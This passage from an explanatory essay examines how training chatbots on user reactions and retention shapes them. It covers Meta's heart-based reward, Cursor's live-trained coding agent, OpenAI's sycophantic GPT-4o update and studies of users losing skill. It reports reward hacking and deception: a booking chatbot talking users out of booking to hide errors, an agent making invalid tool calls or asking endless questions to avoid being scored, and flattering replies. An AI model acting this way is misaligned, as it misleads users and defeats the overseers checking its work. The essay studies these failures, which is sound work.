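In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge still let many of these conversations through, even though it had the error message and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the error and that hiding it counted as deception.

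Steering users into staying at home may be worse for them than lying about a booking, because they may never learn that anything went wrong. A traveller whose booking doesn't exist finds out at the airport, if not before, and complains.

Filtering failed differently in therapy and politics. The judge was good at removing the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on them. This is probably because the highest-rated conversations that pass a filter are the ones closest to being removed, so each round of training moves the chatbot towards the filter's limit and some of its responses go past it.

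The team also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This barely improved the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety examples had worked.

Today's models would make better judges than GPT-4o-mini, and a better judge might have caught the remarks about the weather. But today's models would also make more capable chatbots. The underlying problem is that simulated users in the booking setting disliked hearing about errors. A filter can block one way of avoiding telling them, but the ratings still reward any other way that gets past the filter.

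### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment used real reactions from users of its general assistant, Meta AI. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would receive a heart. Because hearts are rare in ordinary use, they made sure that a tenth of the examples had one.

They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked with retention. People whose first-day conversations had a 10-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs up. These correlations account for a few other factors, such as how much people used the assistant on their first day. They don't show that earning more hearts makes anyone return, because people who already like a product are more likely both to praise it and to keep using it.

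Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama model. In all three, a helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward had a weight of 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then compared the versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million user messages for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
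|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 responses to about 128. The smaller gain of 9.7% is uncertain because its margin of error runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one enthusiastic user may send dozens.

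The fall in helpfulness is easier to judge with a little arithmetic. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of responses, in such a way that the gap between two scores corresponds to the chance that an annotator would prefer one response to the other:

chance of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The gap between the baseline and the strongest heart-trained version is 0.25, which means annotators would prefer the baseline's response in about 56 of 100 comparisons, or about 52 of 100 against the milder version. These losses are modest, but a company that makes many such tradeoffs could lose a lot of helpfulness without any single step looking serious. Safety violations, measured on prompts designed to provoke them, rose by about the same amount in both heart-trained versions.

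The chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

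The strongest version learned to overuse endings such as "bye, sending love!" because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot answered each message with another warm farewell. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

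This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. It is over-service in one sense, because users got more warmth than they had asked for. But they also got less conversation, because the chatbot kept ending chats and dropped follow-up questions, which are a standard way to keep someone talking. Training on Chai's label would have discouraged the same behaviour that training on Meta's label encouraged. Training on user reactions therefore makes chatbots produce whatever tends to come just before the reaction, which isn't always clingy behaviour.

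Han and colleagues suggest a more cautious use for the heart predictor, which is to block the release of any version of the assistant that would please users less. Across ten earlier versions, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They propose using the score alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, following instructions and safety, and warn that on its own it would mostly capture a positive tone. The correlation is also less reassuring than it looks, because none of the ten versions had been trained directly on the score. A chatbot trained that way may score highly only because it has learned to say goodbye.

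### Later training on live traffic

In its later work on character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Meta was more wary of raw user reactions, but not of engagement. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of a model. Meta tested eight of them on the public between August 2024 and April 2025, and seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

The exception was version 12. The reward model trained on user traffic preferred its responses to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the normal range of 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, preferred them only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. The new version also used emojis much more. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce responses for which the reward model's predictions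 were no longer reliable. They now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

Meta noticed this failure because engagement fell. If a chatbot had learned a kind of flattery people respond to, both the predicted reward and the live engagement figures would have risen, and Meta would have mistaken the�change for progress using the same checks.

The team also tested models that predict individual reactions, such as a thumbs up or another message. They judged these unsuitable as direct rewards, for several reasons:

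- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. A reward model then favours flattery, a problem that Nie and colleagues compare to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- Users often ignore a clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- People react at different rates in romantic role-play and in image generation, for example. The reward model can predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the response at all.
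- A user who was already happy earlier in the conversation is more likely to react well, whatever the chatbot writes next.

The team kept two of the predictions, for a thumbs up and for another message, in a smaller role. They help rank candidate responses when the team picks examples for the chatbot to imitate. The main reward comes from paid annotators, who compare pairs of responses and choose the more engaging one. This protects the training from some quirks of user behaviour, but engagement is still part of the goal, and Meta checks the annotators' choices against live engagement figures.

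Removing a bias from the reward may not remove it from the chatbot. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so that emojis could no longer raise the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses two statistical problems with feedback from ordinary behaviour: it has no definite negative examples, and some responses are more likely than others to draw a reaction. For example, a joke may get hearts when an equally good answer about tax gets none, but the missing heart doesn't mean the user disliked the answer. The paper proposes a correction for both problems and reports more accurate reward models as a result. It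 could have helped Meta's heart predictor. But the correction can only improve the estimate of what users like, so it wouldn't solve the problem in the therapy simulation, where the gullible users sincerely liked the responses they got.

### Coding agents that learn from programmers

Coding tools have used acceptance of their suggestions as a signal for years. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, scored each suggestion on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous one, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that this score estimated the chance of acceptance. For Cursor's autocomplete, they preferred to train the model itself to hold back suggestions rather than filter them afterward.

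Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects and runs commands for the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' responses to the agent's work into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for any serious decline, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

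The team found two reward hacks. One involved the tool calls that Composer often has to make, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. In a simplified example, a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and a question scores 0. An agent with a 40% chance of success would lose 0.2 points on average by trying, so it asks a question instead. If further questions also score 0, it can keep asking for as long as the task stays hard. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

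A score of zero for doing nothing suits an autocomplete tool, which should often suggest nothing, but a similar rule rewarded an agent for avoiding the job it had been asked to do. The agent asked too many clarifying questions, whereas at Meta, training on predicted thumbs ratings led to too few. Both problems came from how the reward treated questions, which can help users or waste their time depending on what they need.

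Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is partly true for code, because programmers can run a program and see whether it works. But Cursor discovered the surplus of questions through its own monitoring, and it knew what to look for because it could count edits. The makers of a companion app have no comparable count of the friendships users keep or the good decisions they make.

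Cursor's signals are better than hearts or session length because they are more directly related to the work the user wanted done. But they still record what the programmer did, and a programmer may keep an edit because it is correct or because they no longer know the code well enough to question it.

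## Choosing which model to release by what users come back to

Retention can shape a chatbot even if the company leaves it out of the training rewards. This happens if the company trains several versions, tests them on different groups of users, and releases the one people come back to most. That version then becomes the starting point for the next set, so whatever brought people back carries over. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented example, although part of the account comes from anonymous employees.

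### How A/B tests can breed an unintended trait

A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk may end up with bigger cows without ever weighing one, because bigger cows tend to give more milk. A/B tests can have the same kind of side effect. Suppose a company trains eight candidate versions that differ in many small ways, including how much they flatter people, and releases the one with the best retention. If the candidates' retention follows a bell curve, the best of eight will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Flattery then changes too:

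average rise in flattery = *r* × 1.42 standard deviations

Here *r* is the correlation between flattery and retention among the candidates. If *r* is, for illustration, 0.3, each release adds about 0.43 standard deviations of flattery. Five releases add just over two standard deviations, as long as each new set of candidates starts from the last winner and varies as much as the previous set. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

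If flattery drives people away, *r* is negative and the same tests will gradually remove flattery. Noise in real tests weakens the effect, because the version that appears to win is sometimes not the one people would return to most.

An A/B test provides at most one bit per decision, as the writer who compared such tests to evolution concedes. One bit is enough to choose between a chatbot that flatters and one that doesn't, if ordinary training has already produced both, though it is certainly too little to teach a chatbot how to flatter. Something like this selection seems to have happened with GPT-4o.

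### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is a short statement from the week of the rollback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025 and describes how the company trains and reviews its updates.

Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine the promising ones into a single model. For the April update, OpenAI combined changes to how it used user feedback, how the chatbot remembered past conversations, and how fresh its data was. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

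The new model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed tests without live users, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such A/B tests by thumbs ratings, by which of two responses people prefer, and by patterns of use. Thumbs ratings had also been used to train the model, so it would be expected to do well on that part of the test whether or not it was good for users.

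Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. Its blocking safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to a few people's unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

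The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot's absurd praise. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". Another user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot said the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

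People complained publicly about an update that test users had liked, which can happen because an A/B test measures averages. If most people slightly enjoy extra praise while a minority finds it ridiculous or alarming, the flattering version can win the test and still cause an outcry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in their investigation for the New York Times, attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users". The average user may never have stopped liking the update, in which case a longer test of the same kind would not have caught the problem.

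In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people enjoy at first but tire of within weeks. But if the company judged long-term satisfaction by whether people were still using ChatGPT, the change would not help much, because users who depended on the chatbot would count as satisfied.

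In its second statement, OpenAI made more concrete promises. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions or imperfect measurements and the A/B results looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish each update's known limitations. Under these rules, the testers' unease in April could have stopped the release. But OpenAI could still use engagement to choose among the versions that passed these checks.

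### How much return visits counted

Neither statement mentions return visits, although "patterns of use" could include them. The evidence that the April update did better on retention comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial at a company where impressive research had mattered more than popularity. By April 2025, according to the investigation, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for his team.

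Engineers narrowed many candidates for the April update down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, one team member said. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

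If these recollections are right, some staff had identified the sycophancy more clearly before the release than OpenAI's account suggests. The case would also be the closest thing to a public example of retention helping to select a flattering model. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figure for the difference in daily returns. HH also won on users' direct preferences, so OpenAI might have released it even if it hadn't improved retention.

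The rollback did not remove all of the flattery. OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced responses". That version, known as GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on X had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Because OpenAI was choosing between whole models, it could not keep those gains without also keeping some of the sycophancy.

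OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson Hannah Wong repeated the company's view that when users come back, it is a sign that the product is useful. Neither statement explains how the company would recognise a version that people came back to because it flattered them.

### Usage targets and the "code red"

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Many users found it cold. By October, Altman was ready to loosen the restrictions that OpenAI had added to protect people in distress. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots' responses to delusional users, quotes him acknowledging that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". A company that ignored this drawback of caution would serve most of its users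 badly.

Four employees told the Times that Turley declared a "Code Orange" that month, writing that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, alongside the company's target of a billion weekly users.

A team can reach a target like this in different ways. A faster chatbot might attract more people, and so might a more flattering one. At first, the team would see the same rise on its dashboard either way.

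Altman went further in early December and declared a "code red". OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red to show how urgently a product needs improving, according to Quartz. Much of what he asked for was ordinary product work, such as making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and able to answer a wider range of questions. He also wanted more personalisation. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that his memo also called for "better use of user signals". As an example, he said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two models and pick the one they prefer.

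The fuller text of the Journal's report, which Low (2025) reposted on his blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of the model that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena. The number of daily users also rose, an increase that one person who had worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

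This account comes entirely from unnamed staff. If it is accurate, it suggests that people were drawn more by how GPT-4o talked than by any gain in its ability to reason. That doesn't prove flattery drew them, because a model can get better at drafting emails or explaining a recipe without improving at science. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, according to people who worked on it, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

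OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. In October, OpenAI had reported that changes to GPT-5 led to 65% fewer responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, publicly described the code red as "a way of forcing company focus".

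In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann interprets the memo as a decision to pursue engagement even if that makes models more sycophantic. The published parts of the memo don't go that far, but they do show that seven months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's chief executive wanted to improve and expand the use of reactions.

### When users demand their old model back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, partly because they had become attached to the old model. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

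Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, 13% described relying on it for work, and about 6% did both. These figures cover only posts from the campaign, so they don't measure how common such feelings were among ChatGPT users in general. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for a public audience may exaggerate their grief.

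Many protesters also objected to losing the choice of model. Lai found that posts describing the change as forced were more likely to speak of users' rights, and considers the loss of choice a key catalyst of the movement. One creative professional complained that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to business, an ordinary grievance that anyone who lost a tool they relied on for work might share. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, draws on research into companion apps to interpret the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. That seems too simple, given how many of the posts were about work or choice.

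The same paper reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make a harmful model harder to remove even if it isn't trying to prevent its removal. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes in its history of the movement that OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The company thus considered some of what the protesters felt they had lost to be an improvement.

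Attachment can also bias an A/B test against a healthier replacement. Someone who talks to the old version every evening may leave if the company moves them to a less warm one, even though a newcomer would be equally happy with either. Their departure then counts against the new version, though the cause is the broken attachment. Comparing only new users, as Chai did in its retention test, would remove much of this bias, but it would leave out the existing users a company is afraid of losing.

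On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been several times higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions of daily users. The share among users who could choose GPT-4o must also have been above 0.1%, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

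Users protested again. In a press release, the #keep4o community rejected descriptions of the model as excessively flattering or emotionally dangerous, and said that people relied on it for professional, creative and clinical stability. This time OpenAI went ahead with removing the model, though business and education customers kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages.

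So the demand delayed the withdrawal by about six months. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A setting that users choose is less troubling than a flattering default because it affects only the people who choose it. GPT-5.2 also had extra safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o, and Fortune reported that GPT-4o's devotees disliked the new model partly for that reason.

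### What companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI continued to cite users' reactions as a reason for changing its models. In its 2026 release notes, it said that GPT-5.3 Instant improved tone, relevance and conversational flow in response to user feedback, and noted that problems in these areas don't always show up in benchmarks. That is a good reason to listen to users, but "feedback" can mean written complaints, ratings or return visits, and these may favour different versions.

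News reports show that OpenAI's leaders were still watching growth closely. Early in the year, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month and that an updated chat model would ship that week, according to The Decoder, which cited CNBC. In April, Bloomberg relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the rate of subscriber cancellations remained a challenge. These reports don't establish that OpenAI based any particular release on retention. Meta has been more open about its character chatbots. Nie and colleagues published the change in engagement for each version that the company tested on the public.

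Legal demands may make more information public. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on its engagement and retention strategies and on model sycophancy, among other subjects, Tom's Hardware reported. Eight other states sued the company in October, alleging that ChatGPT was too agreeable and engaging, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI pointed to its protections for young users in response. If the A/B results for HH become public, they would show how large its advantage in daily returns was.

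## Dependence through loss of the user's own skill and judgement

A programmer who lets an AI tool write all their code gets less practice at writing it. If their skill declines, they will need the tool for jobs they could once do alone, and they will open it more often. The company then sees a more engaged user, just as it would if the tool had improved. The earlier comparison between an assistant that solves tasks and one that teaches relied only on the assumption that people who can do a task themselves come back less. People whose tasks the AI solves may also come to need it more.

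Each link in this chain needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The product does the task | Records of what people ask for and what they do with the answer |
| The user practises less | Observation of people working with and without the product |
| Unaided ability falls | A test without the product, compared with people who never had it |
| Use rises as a result | Measurements of the same people's ability and use over time |
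| The metric records success | Ratings or usage figures for people who have become dependent |

Companies have plenty of evidence about the first and last links in the chain, but little about the ones in between. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that usage records show tasks and outputs, but not whether people are getting better at doing the tasks alone. Experiments can measure this change in skill, though usually in small or unusual groups.

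### Students and programmers who learn less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. One group practised maths with only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. According to PsyPost, the trial ran over four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

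The chatbots improved students' work during practice. But once the students lost access, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used it as a "crutch". Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, so the damage came less from using AI than from the kind of help it gave.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among working programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, where Shen was a fellow. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%), and didn't finish the tasks significantly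 faster.

This trial also offers direct evidence of lost practice. The AI group spent less time writing code, and its typical member ran into one error, compared with three in the other group. Quiz scores differed most on questions about finding bugs, a skill programmers need to check an AI's work.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

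| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

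The people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly what the group without AI must have scored, given the overall gap. They chose how to work, so they may have been keener or more able to begin with, and the groups are tiny. Still, the four people in the third row sent the assistant 5 to 15 queries each and learned the least, which should concern anyone who uses message counts as a metric.

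*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people practised fractions for about ten minutes, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI group then lost access without warning and solved 57% of the final problems, while the others solved 74%. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the team had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and the AI could help weak participants avoid exclusion. The second trial used an unaided test to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the others 77%. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the others 89%.

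People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, although in the second trial this difference was small enough to be chance. In that trial, the losses were concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the opening test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were weaker to begin with. But everyone took the final test immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

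### Doctors who already have the skill

A student who learns less than their classmates hasn't necessarily lost a skill. The best-known evidence that people actually lose skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video as they work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The estimated fall is 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

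The study did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal variation, other trends over time or a change in the mix of patients could explain the result. The patient mix seems a particular concern because the centres were by then using AI for some patients and not others.

A Norwegian trial with a better design found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

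| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. AI had helped them while they used it but had no lasting effect on their performance.

The two studies are easiest to compare by odds ratio, where a figure below 1 means doctors became less likely to find a growth. The ratio was 0.69 in the Polish study and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegian doctors. The plausible range for the Norwegian figure, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes a fall as large as the main Polish estimate but not a smaller one. However, the studies counted different kinds of growth, and some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did very few procedures in the last phase (one did only 14). *Long-term learning and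 not deskilling*, an editorial on a further study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, also describes a "reassuring signal". There is fairly good evidence that learners learn less when AI gives them the answers, but only weak evidence that experts lose skills they already have.

### From lower ability to more use

Participants in the skill trials took the final test without AI, so the trials couldn't show whether people who had become less able would have used it more. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* suggests how this might happen. When AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder by comparison and they are more tempted to ask for help again. This is plausible but untested. The four programmers who began by asking the AI questions and ended by handing it the work fit this explanation, but they may just have been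 short of time.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, and 74 of them agreed that they were dependent. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot. The others typically used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups.

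Participants associated dependence with habitually turning to the chatbot in many kinds of situations, using it to save time, and handing it the work of learning, making decisions or managing emotions. One programmer had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it. Another participant knew they could learn without a chatbot but sometimes felt almost helpless without one.

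Existing questionnaires on AI dependence described these people poorly. On average, the 74 disagreed with the questionnaires' statements, many of which come from research on addiction or emotional attachment. For example, the typical answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the strongest possible disagreement. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. A company that screened its users with such a questionnaire could miss most of those who say they depend on its product.

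The scales may not be the whole explanation, though, because the same people also tended to disagree with the plainly worded, non-clinical statement that they relied "too much" on chatbots. Some may feel dependent and not mind, which would be closer to ordinary reliance. Others may call themselves dependent because they use chatbots often, which would make the link between dependence and frequency of use partly circular. The survey also can't show that anyone's skills had declined, or that a decline had caused the extra use.

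Even so, frequency had a stronger association with self-described dependence than any other usage question, and companies generally treat frequent use as good news.

### How users rate conversations in which they hand over judgement

People can also hand over decisions about what is true, what is right and what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

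One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales.

| What the AI may distort | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | Confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
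| Actions | The user asks for advice on minor decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software.

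The 0.076% figure is less reliable than it looks. Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If Claude wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for most of the figure. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise.

There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures may be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

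The team analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average, on all three scales. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users had taken on false beliefs were still rated above average, while those that showed distorted actions or value judgements, often with expressions of regret, were rated much lower than average. Ratings can therefore help to identify harm that users notice, but users may rate a conversation highly when they don't notice that it harmed them.

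This is the best evidence for the last link in the chain, but it concerns ratings rather than return visits. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

High user ratings alone also don't determine what training will do. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to select among them. This selection changed the rate of disempowering answers very little. Rewarding broader qualities may therefore avoid the increase that raw ratings could encourage, but this reward model did little to reduce disempowering answers.

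### Whether a metric causes the loss

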